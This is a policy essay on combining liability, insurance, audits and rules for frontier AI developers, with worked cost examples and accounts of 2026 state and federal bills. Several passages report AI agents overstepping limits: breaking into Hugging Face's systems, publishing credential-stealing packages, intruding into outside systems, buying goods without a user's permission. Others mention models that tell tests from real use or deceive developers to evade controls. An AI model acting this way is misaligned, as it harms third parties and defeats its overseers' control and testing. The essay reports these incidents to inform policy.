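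The required amount of cover has to be high enough. With $200 million, the same developer would choose only basic precautions. Texas required bonds by law, but in 2015 they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, and that at least eight of them had burst with brine since the previous October. Legislators then passed stricter well-plugging rules, which the state must start to enforce in September 2027.

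Instead of requiring insurance, a government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of their own assets. Trout reports that economic theory is mixed on which requirement is better. Holding assets may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when the company mainly controls how bad the accident will be, but AI developers can influence both. Only the very richest companies could meet a minimum large enough to cover a catastrophe.

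Neither requirement can cover the largest losses. Weil understood that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion, enough for about a thousand deaths at $10 million each. Under his proposal, a developer would insure against harms up to a threshold, and courts would use punitive damages to charge it for the risk of larger harms. The threshold would start low and rise for any developer that could prove it had more cover. If a developer managed to buy a $100 billion policy, for example, only the risk of losses above $100 billion would count towards punitive damages.

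### The nuclear pool

American nuclear power has had compulsory cover for very large accidents since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and in 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065. The operator of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators, including the one responsible, contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

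The pool provides far more money than most operators could alone, and the contributions give each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. But the operator that causes an accident contributes no more per reactor than the others, so its own incentive to be careful has to come from its insurance premiums, the loss of its plant and the federal regulator.

Trout has argued for similar liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit. But AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the contributions from the nuclear pool. The largest companies may be able to afford that, but a $16 billion fund would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

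A limit on liability leaves any loss above it with victims or taxpayers, and developers have no financial reason to prevent that extra loss. Trout suggests that the government could insure the part that private companies can't, charge developers a premium based on the risk, and spend the money on safety work. This would work even for disasters that come without warning, because developers would pay before any accident. But for a $1 trillion loss, the fair premium would be $100,000, $10 million or $1 billion, depending on which of the three estimates in the punitive-damages table is used, and an official would have to choose one before the model's release.

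## How rules and liability affect what is learned about the risk

An official who must choose between a premium of $100,000 and one of $1 billion needs better evidence about the danger. Much of that evidence can come only from developers, which have the models, the computers and many of the experts. How long people disagree about AI risk therefore depends partly on whether the law gives developers a reason to look for dangers and share what they find.

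### Why a developer might want to know

A developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks the chance of the $1 billion accident is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Under strict liability, and with no further evidence, its cheapest choice is extensive precautions, at an expected total of $14.55 million. If a test could reveal the probability, the developer would take no precautions at 0.1%, for an expected cost of $1 million, and extensive precautions at 5%, for $17 million. The average is $9 million, which is $5.55 million less than without the test, so the developer would pay up to $5.55 million for the test under strict liability and nothing if it never had to pay for accidents.

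According to *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), Steven Shavell proved in 1992 that strict liability motivates firms to investigate their risks when they can get conclusive evidence at a fixed cost. Later economists found that this result is less reliable when the evidence may be inconclusive, as it usually is for AI.

Lawsuits also uncover evidence, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. Ramakrishnan notes that people suing for negligence have good reason to investigate a developer's safety procedures, its internal debates and the precautions it rejected. He cites research which found that private lawsuits helped start some car recalls. Victims have less reason to investigate under strict liability, since they can win without proving negligence, although the hope of punitive damages still gives them some.

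### Why it might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks that liability can make developers less willing to investigate. Companies already have commercial reasons not to investigate thoroughly, since bad news about a product damages their reputation. If a developer tests a model, finds a danger and writes it down, victims' lawyers can later use the document to argue that the model caused the injury. They can also use it to show that the company knew of the danger, which may persuade a jury to award punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test has no such document, and one that has already found something worrying has a reason not to investigate further, discuss it in writing or publish it.

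Makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. AI developers face much less such pressure. Ramakrishnan sees no good reason to assume that AI developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he doesn't think they act purely out of self-interest.

Under negligence, what the developer knew helps a court decide whether it took reasonable care, so a test record can hurt a developer that ignored a danger and protect one that acted on it. Ramakrishnan says strict liability only partly solves the problem of test records being used against developers. Victims don't have to prove that the developer knew anything, but juries can still award punitive damages, or more for pain and suffering, against a company that knew. Evidence about causation also becomes more damaging to the developer,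 because a victim who proves that the model caused her injury no longer has to prove carelessness as well.

The table applies this to the developer that considers 0.1% and 5% equally likely. It assumes that the test is free and reveals the true probability, and it leaves out punitive damages.

| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
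| Strict liability; every harm leads to payment | $14.55m | $9m | Yes |
| Strict liability; one harm in five leads to payment, but every harm does if a test has revealed the danger | $4.55m | $8.6m | No |
| Negligence; the court expects only basic precautions from a developer that hasn't tested | $2m | $6m | No |
| Negligence; the court treats the failure to test as careless | $14.55m | $6m | Yes |

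When only one harm in five leads to payment, the developer saves about $4 million by not testing. It then takes basic precautions whatever the danger, which leaves society $5.75 million worse off than if it had tested and made the right choice. A bad result on record would deter testing if it raised victims' chance of payment from 20% to anything above about 28%.

If developers have to pay for every harm they cause, a record showing that they knew of the danger does not increase ordinary damages. Making claims easier to prove, as the European Union is doing, can therefore encourage testing as well as compensate victims. Under negligence, the incentive to test depends mostly on whether courts expect a careful developer to have tested for the danger, and courts have decided very few AI cases.

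Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages against developers that failed to discover and disclose an incident, or that didn't employ credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of such a company might have to pay personally. But these penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so they might have to be very large. If one harm in five led to payment, the extra damages for not testing would have to exceed about $1.6 billion. A rule requiring the test could achieve the same result with a fine of just over $4 million, if inspectors caught every developer that skipped the test.

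He doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because people understood too little about AI safety to write detailed rules. By 2026 he had concluded that developers must have a legal duty to investigate their risks, and that officials or independent firms must have the power to check that they do.

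### Rules that reward ignorance

Badly designed rules can also discourage investigation. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful, and a regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, evidence of harm can only lead to a fine for the firm. If the regulator would ban such a product, evidence might persuade it to allow the product, but the fine needed to make the regulator choose efficiently would take all the profit. The firm doesn't investigate in either case. Competition leads each firm to investigate less, though the chance that at least one discovers the harm may still rise.

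The model applies to products such as asbestos, which a firm can't easily change once it knows they are harmful. An AI developer can often retrain a system or add safeguards, so it has more to gain from finding a fault early. The firm in the model is also free not to investigate, whereas a legislature could require it to.

The same problem can arise under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But developers need only summarise the assessments they choose to carry out, as the proposals accompanying LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explain. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

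### Testing before release and learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the chance that it is good and sees all later evidence. The firm pays for tests before release. After release, evidence comes from use, which has no direct cost but harms the public if the product is bad. An ideal planner would release the product once the estimate was high enough, abandon it if the estimate fell too low first, and withdraw it after release if later evidence was bad enough.

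A firm that earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one would, without regulation, release its product immediately and never withdraw it. If the firm collects all the benefits of a good product, strict liability for the full harm leads it to test, release and withdraw exactly as a social planner would. If some of the benefits go to other people, full liability makes the firm give up on testing too soon, because testing is an investment in getting to market and liability makes the market less profitable. The firm would test more if a regulator instead ordered it to withdraw the product at the point where liability would have led it to.

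Henry and colleagues conclude that governments should combine liability with an approval system when a product's benefits to others are small. Liability then stops firms from repeatedly testing a doubtful product in the hope of getting it approved. When those benefits are large, they recommend removing liability and making the standards for approval and withdrawal more lenient than the planner's. Ramakrishnan thinks AI has large benefits for people who don't pay for it. If so, the model gives some support to protecting AI developers from liability.

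But the model rules out the behaviour that worries him, because it assumes the firm can't hide a bad result. Henry and colleagues defend this assumption for medicines on the grounds that drug companies have to disclose their trial results. In that case, a prescriptive rule supplies the evidence. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the starting probability, and that withdrawing a bad product stops the harm, which isn't true of an AI model whose weights are already public.

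Models of AI adoption differ on whether people can learn about AI's harms by waiting or only by using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) concludes that society should adopt such technologies gradually while it learns about the risks. Its model assumes that evidence arrives over time, however little people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harms by using the technology.

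His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each period if everyone adopts it. With probability *μ* it is harmful and also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm, and full adoption reveals it for certain. If the government can reverse adoption, the expected value of adopting AI fully at the start is

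(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

where *δ* is the weight given to the second period. The first term is the expected gain or loss while people are finding out, and the second is the gain from continuing if AI turns out to be safe. Adoption is worthwhile if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoff gives a plus.)

Suppose the benefit is $1 billion, the damage is $4 billion and both periods count equally. A government that couldn't learn anything should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If use reveals the harm, the limit rises to 40%. At 30%, for example, the government expects to lose $200 million in the first period and gain $700 million in the second.

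If adoption is irreversible, the same government shouldn't adopt AI at 30%, but at 27% it should start at a little under half of full scale. More generally, Gans finds that the chance to learn makes optimistic governments slow down when they can't undo their choice, but can lead pessimistic ones to try AI on a limited scale. If laboratories can find the harm without anyone using AI, learning is never a reason to adopt it faster.

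Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by use would be a terrible way to find out about a disaster that society might not survive. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that laboratory tests before release could miss dangerous abilities, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

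The case for learning by use also depends on the government hearing about the harm. If the government in the 30% example heard about it only half the time, its expected gain over the two periods would fall from $500 million to $50 million.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, including the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and published its findings on August 26.

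*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that the break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found and disclosed three intrusions into outside systems that it had not previously noticed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

These companies revealed more than one might expect from Ramakrishnan's argument, although Hugging Face had already made the first break-in public. Other incidents took longer to emerge. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The disclosed incidents do not show how many others companies missed or kept to themselves.

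American state law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the July break-in. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's law also doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027 (ML Strategies, 2026).

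European law was also unclear about whether the break-in had to be reported. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model was mainly responsible for the break-in. However, OpenAI had released another of the models involved while the incident was under way, and LawAI considers this the more natural basis for a duty to report.

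Liability didn't produce the missing information either. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, so it couldn't use a lawsuit to demand OpenAI's documents. Slabe thinks this made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

Public officials then asked for the information themselves. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and on August 24 Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws. California's governor ordered officials to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that would cover a loss of control over a model. After a breach at Anthropic, the Trump administration demanded immediate disclosure in October, and its AI task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Eastland reports.

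### Duties to report and duties to accept an audit

People who disagree about the size of the risk can support a duty to report incidents more easily than most measures, because each side can expect the reports to persuade the other. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% expects them to show that serious failures are rare, while someone who puts it at 5% expects them to show the opposite.

Undecided legislators have even more to gain from evidence. The legislator who gave the 5% view a 25% chance could do no better than require basic precautions, which left her with an expected loss of $3.6 million. Evidence that settled the question would save her that loss. A reporting duty that cost $100,000 would therefore be worth having even if it had only about a 1-in-36 chance of settling the question.

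Even the Forecasting Research Institute's best questions would barely have narrowed the argument about extinction, and reports are unlikely to settle it. Reports could be much more useful for learning about smaller accidents, which happen often enough for people to count.

If developers must report only incidents that materially increase catastrophic risk, reporting depends on the disputed probability. A developer that sincerely holds the 0.1% view may decide that an incident doesn't qualify and not report it. Arnold and Llerena add that people often can't judge whether an incident qualifies until they have the information a report would provide. LawAI therefore recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if nobody is harmed. It also recommends requiring reports of near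 misses.

SB 53 requires an incident report to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A report with only these details wouldn't have shown how secure OpenAI's test environment was, what instructions the models had received or how long the company took to notice the break-in. LawAI proposes letting state officials demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and require developers to keep the evidence for five years. It also proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a company that must report only the incidents it knows about has another reason not to look for them.

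Audits can find problems before an incident, but only if the auditor has a standard to apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could comply with SB 53 by stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept complete logs and reported every incident without knowing whether the chance of an accident is 0.1% or 5%. But she needs an estimate of the danger to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, as the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers. A legislature that can't agree on an estimate could start with audits that check only whether developers did what they promised and reported what happened, then use the findings to decide which precautions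 to require.

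## Using rules and liability together

A government could require audits of AI developers and still hold them liable for harm, just as drivers must obey speed limits and also pay for the injuries they cause. Legislators would then have to decide how much to rely on each.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell proposed four factors for choosing between regulation and liability: whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for all the harm they might do, whether victims would sue, and how much each approach costs to run.

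A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in his garden. Liability works well here because he knows better than any official how likely the tree is to hit his neighbour's garage. He can probably pay for the damage, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the courts get involved only if the tree hits something. Other cases favour regulation. Officials can easily learn how to pasteurise milk, a nuclear accident could cost more than its operator owns, and people who get cancer from a chemical may never find out what made them ill. Shavell thinks governments have roughly followed his tests in practice, although interest groups also influence what governments do.

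The table applies the tests to three kinds of AI harm.

| Test | Injury to a chatbot user | An agent's break-in at another firm | A mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Disputed |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes, if it is large | Usually | No |
| Would victims sue? | Some would | Often not | Perhaps not |
| Which tool costs less to run? | Liability, unless injuries are very common | Liability | Possibly rules, since there are few developers |

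Liability works fairly well for serious injuries to chatbot users, because the developer has records of the conversations and bereaved families have been willing to sue. But a smaller company may be unable to pay, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission. If an agent did this to a million people, they would lose about $31 million in total, but few would sue unless lawyers could combine their claims, so a rule requiring refunds would be more useful than liability.

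Lawsuits are an unreliable response to break-ins. The law may not compensate a company for investigating an intrusion that did no damage, and Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Legislators could make investigation costs recoverable, but they can't make a company sue a firm it wants to keep working with, so a duty to report break-ins would still help.

The case for rules is strongest when the risk is a mass-casualty event. No developer could pay for a million deaths, and the courts might not be working afterwards. The developer knows its model best, but a government may know more about how terrorists obtain weapons. Rules may also cost no more to enforce than liability. Inspectors have to visit thousands of restaurants to prevent a few fires, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each inspection cost $5 million, inspecting all five would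 cost $25 million.

Shavell's tests therefore favour rules for the harms that legislators disagree about most. But if liability stays in place, those rules don't have to be strict.

### A modest rule backed by liability

In the model in Shavell's companion paper, firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for everyone. Let *h* be the harm a firm would cause, *y* its assets and *q* the probability that its victims sue. Under liability alone, the firm chooses the spending on care *x* that minimises

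*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. If there is a rule as well, the firm spends either this amount or the legal minimum, whichever is higher.

In Shavell's numerical example, a firm's potential harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The ideal spending on care ranges from about $69 for the safest firm to $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator relying on a rule alone should require $86.12. That amount is right for a firm in the middle, but it makes safer firms spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. The next table gives the best standard if firms are also liable.

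| Firms' assets | Probability that victims sue | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that spend more because of the standard | Better tool if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 | Liability |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 | Liability |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them | Rule |

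In the first two rows, using both tools works better than using either alone. Liability leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than the required minimum, so the regulator can lower that minimum and waste less of the safer firms' money. In the third row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum, so it adds nothing to the rule. If every firm expected to pay for all the harm it caused, liability alone would be best.

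Shavell then supposes that every accident does an extra $0, $10,000 or $20,000 of harm, and that only the regulator knows which. The firms assume it is $10,000, the average. For firms with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $70 if they are right and $81 if the extra harm is $20,000. If there is no extra harm, the regulator should require nothing, because the firms are already too careful. A rule is therefore most useful when firms underestimate the danger, as many people think AI developers do. But Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the true harm, whereas in AI policy the regulator's estimate is also in dispute.

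*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models a combination of this kind for AI. In the model, nobody knows how much harm a new algorithm will do to other people. Neither an approval system nor compulsory testing produces the best outcome on its own. But if testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. One explanation is that developers learn from testing how dangerous their systems are, and liability gives them a reason to act on the results. Because testing is compulsory, they can't avoid it for fear that a bad result would help victims in court.

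### A low floor in the running example

A legislature can set a useful minimum for AI without knowing which estimate of the danger is right. Suppose developers are strictly liable for the $1 billion accident but think its probability is only 0.1%, so they take no precautions. A law requiring basic precautions would waste $1.5 million if they are right. If the true probability is 5%, it would reduce the total cost from $50 million to $27 million, a saving of $23 million. Let *w* be the chance that the 5% view is right. The law is worth passing if

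*w* × $23m > (1 − *w*) × $1.5m

which is true whenever *w* is above about 6%. A legislator who is 90% sure that the developers are right should still vote for it. Extensive precautions would beat basic ones only if the 5% view had at least a 49% chance.

If some developers estimate the danger correctly, liability accounts for more of the reduction in risk. The table shows how much more each policy costs society than the best choice.

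| Policy | True probability 0.1% | True probability 5%, but the developer believes 0.1% | True probability 5%, and the developer knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0 | $33m | $0 |
| Rule requiring basic precautions | $1.5m | $10m | $10m |
| Basic rule and liability | $1.5m | $10m | $0 |
| Rule requiring extensive precautions | $11.1m | $0 | $0 |

In this example, keeping liability alongside the basic rule never makes the outcome worse, and it saves $10 million when the developer knows about the danger. Legislators who distrust developers' judgement can therefore vote for the rule and still get the benefit of liability if some developers turn out to be well informed.

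Liability also weakens the case for a strict rule. Suppose that if the danger is 5%, there is an even chance that the developer will recognise it. Extensive precautions are then better than a basic rule combined with liability only if the 5% view has more than about a 66% chance of being right, compared with 49% without liability. This is a form of Shavell's result that a regulator who can rely on liability should set a lower standard.

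The basic rule also becomes less valuable. With an even chance that the developer recognises the danger, the rule is worth adding to liability only if the 5% view has about a 12% chance of being right. If the realistic alternative to 0.1% is 1% rather than 5%, and developers are sure to miss the danger, the required chance rises to 33%.

These calculations also assume that the basic precautions halve the probability of an accident. Legislators can disagree widely about the danger and still support a low floor, but they need some agreement that the required precautions work.

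### Breaking a rule and following one

A rule can make it easier for victims to win in court. In most American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident. The victim still has to prove that the breach caused the injury, but not that the required precaution was worth its cost.

This works less well if developers write their own rules, as they do under California's SB 53. If breaking a published safety promise counted as negligence, a developer could protect itself by promising less. A fixed minimum avoids this problem because the developer can't lower it.

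Following the rules usually gives a developer only partial protection from liability. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Shavell's model helps explain why this is sensible. The best standard is often deliberately low, because liability is supposed to give the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it. If compliance were a complete defence, a developer that knew the danger was 5% could take only basic precautions, leaving society $10 million worse off than if the developer remained liable.

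A complete defence makes more sense if the government already knows the right precautions and requires them. But then legislators or officials have to agree on a strict standard, and a low floor was meant to avoid the need for that agreement. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI raises a related concern about California, that developers will ask what would stop the state's attorney general from proving a violation instead of what would make their systems safe.

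Federal law can shield a company from liability by overriding state tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue a drug company even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The rulings differed largely because of the device statute's wording, so an approval system for AI might leave liability in place or remove most of it, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

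Stan reports that the Senate draft negotiators discussed in September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws. If its final wording also blocked ordinary tort claims, developers might gain broad protection that few people had debated. That protection would also affect insurance. The Institute for Law & AI points out that premiums stop reflecting the risk if companies don't have to pay for the harm they cause, even if insurance is compulsory.

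### Protection in exchange for certification

A safe harbour shields a firm from liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Its supporters see it as a way to get developers to accept oversight voluntarily. Haykel explains that immunity can also encourage companies to be open about their practices, so that auditors can find problems before anyone is hurt. Immunity would address the worry that victims' lawyers will use a developer's safety tests against it.

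The most developed proposal is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models, although they would remain subject to other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. The private bodies would compete with one another, and the government would oversee them to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

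Ball wants the private bodies to certify companies instead of individual models. Companies update their models almost weekly, and rules that define a frontier model by its training can miss models built with a new method. A body that certified the company could also examine its internal systems and research practices. It could pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

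The next table shows how different forms of protection would work if the $1 billion accident resulted from a customer's misuse. In the table, any developer without protection is strictly liable. In the last row, a developer can get protection by publishing a safety plan that costs $100,000 and has no effect on the danger.

| What protects a developer from liability | True probability 0.1% | True probability 5%, but the developer believes 0.1% | True probability 5%, and the developer knows it |
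|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the basic precautions, which the law requires | $1.5m | $10m | $10m |
| Optional certification for basic precautions | $0 | $33m | $10m |
| Optional certification for extensive precautions | $0 | $33m | $0 |
| Publishing a plan | $0.1m | $33.1m | $33.1m |

The developer that most underestimates the danger won't seek optional certification. If it believes the 0.1% figure, it expects to pay only $1 million in damages, so it won't spend even $2 million to avoid them. A developer that knows the risk is 5% will seek certification, but if the certifier requires only basic precautions, the developer will take fewer than it would have under liability. Ball's "heightened" standard matters because a high enough standard keeps certification from making the informed developer less careful.

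The protection is also worth only as much as the liability it removes. If one harm in five led to payment, a developer that knew the danger was 5% could take basic precautions and expect a total cost of $7 million, so it wouldn't spend $12 million on extensive precautions to get certified. Weakening liability in general would therefore make Ball's scheme less attractive to developers.

The example leaves out some advantages of his plan. Certifiers might discover better precautions, and competition between them would let legislators see which methods worked before making any compulsory. The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of licensed private verifiers but requires the largest developers to use them.

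### Illinois chooses audits

Illinois legislators considered a much easier way for developers to gain protection from liability in 2026. Under SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

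Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer that had published the right documents could have owed $900 million for a $900 million accident but might have owed nothing for a $1 billion one. The shield covered only the largest accidents, for which developers already have too little reason to take precautions because they can't pay for all the harm.

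OpenAI said it supported SB 3444, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic called the bill's liability safe harbour a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and testified for a rival, SB 3261, which required independent audits and incident reports. In May, OpenAI told the state Senate in written testimony that it did not support the safe harbour. It said it had backed SB 3444 because the bill helped align state and national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence about liability for approval. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a later version of SB 3261.

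The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. Under the new law, auditors will check whether the largest developers follow their own published safety frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reports that the industry group TechNet had objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Auditing a company against its own framework makes those determinations less subjective, but does little to address a framework that is too weak.

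Legislators amended SB 315 to state that it gives private citizens no new way to sue, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Victims therefore can't sue under the Act itself, but they may still be able to cite a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later.

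Those penalties may be too small to enforce even the modest precautions in the example. Suppose a developer that believes the 0.1% figure has promised to take basic precautions. Breaking the promise would save it $2 million but raise its expected damages by $0.5 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be fined, but a $3 million fine would. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness because it also caps penalties at $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

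### Combining the tools in Congress

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to the combination Shavell recommends. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced its outline on November 19, 2026. The act would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

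Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could therefore satisfy the evaluators and still have to pay the victims of a break-in by its model.

Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. States could add stricter rules, so Congress would not have to settle all of the dispute about the danger. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and its sponsors were still asking for comments on the text. A developer's duties would also depend heavily on what evaluators asked for, so much of the disagreement about adequate precautions would shift to the evaluators.

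Lori Trahan has put the two tools in separate bills, so Congress could pass either without the other. Her revised FRONTIER Act contains the regulatory system, while her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reports. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, written for state legislatures, would add strict liability for catastrophes without displacing existing claims or regulators' powers.

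### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Most scholars in this debate want both rules and liability, and disagree mainly about which should be primary. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law was important but secondary, and should mostly fill gaps until the government introduced proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should come first and rules should fill the gaps it leaves.

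Van der Merwe and his co-authors doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms. Weil answered with his proposal for punitive damages after smaller accidents. He conceded that a jury would find it very hard to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but argued that a regulator has to estimate it too, at least implicitly, and has to do it earlier and with less evidence.

This is a good argument against a strict rule or an approval system, but a weaker one against a low floor, which needs a much less precise estimate. In the running example, a legislator only has to decide whether the 5% view has more than about a 6% chance of being right, whereas under Weil's proposal the damages rise in proportion to the probability the jury accepts.

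Weil also argued that, for the same reduction in risk, rules hold back innovation at least as much as liability does. He thought officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax. He added that if a rule is clearly worth its cost, a developer that expects to pay for accidents will probably do what the rule requires even without it.

That last argument holds only if the developer recognises the danger and can pay. Van der Merwe and his co-authors had similarly worried that irrational developers might carry on despite the threat of liability. Weil again proposed compulsory insurance, which he called "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. Both sides therefore want someone to check the developer's judgement before release, but Weil would mostly leave this to insurers and his critics would leave it to a public authority.

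They also disagreed about whether nuclear power was a good model. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested that the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability, might suit AI. Weil objected that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He thought only a global ban above some level of capability would ensure safety, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. This is a strong argument against capping liability, but not against a modest safety requirement, which can be worth having even if it leaves much of the danger in place.

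Weil accepted that liability has gaps. It works badly when no smaller accidents come before a disaster, or when companies can move to countries with weaker laws. Developers may be unable to defend themselves against hackers working for a foreign government, so he thought security rules and direct government help might be necessary. Some harms are also too indirect for a lawsuit. If Meta released a model's weights, Chinese developers learned from them, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for the result. Weil thought this might justify regulating open releases directly.

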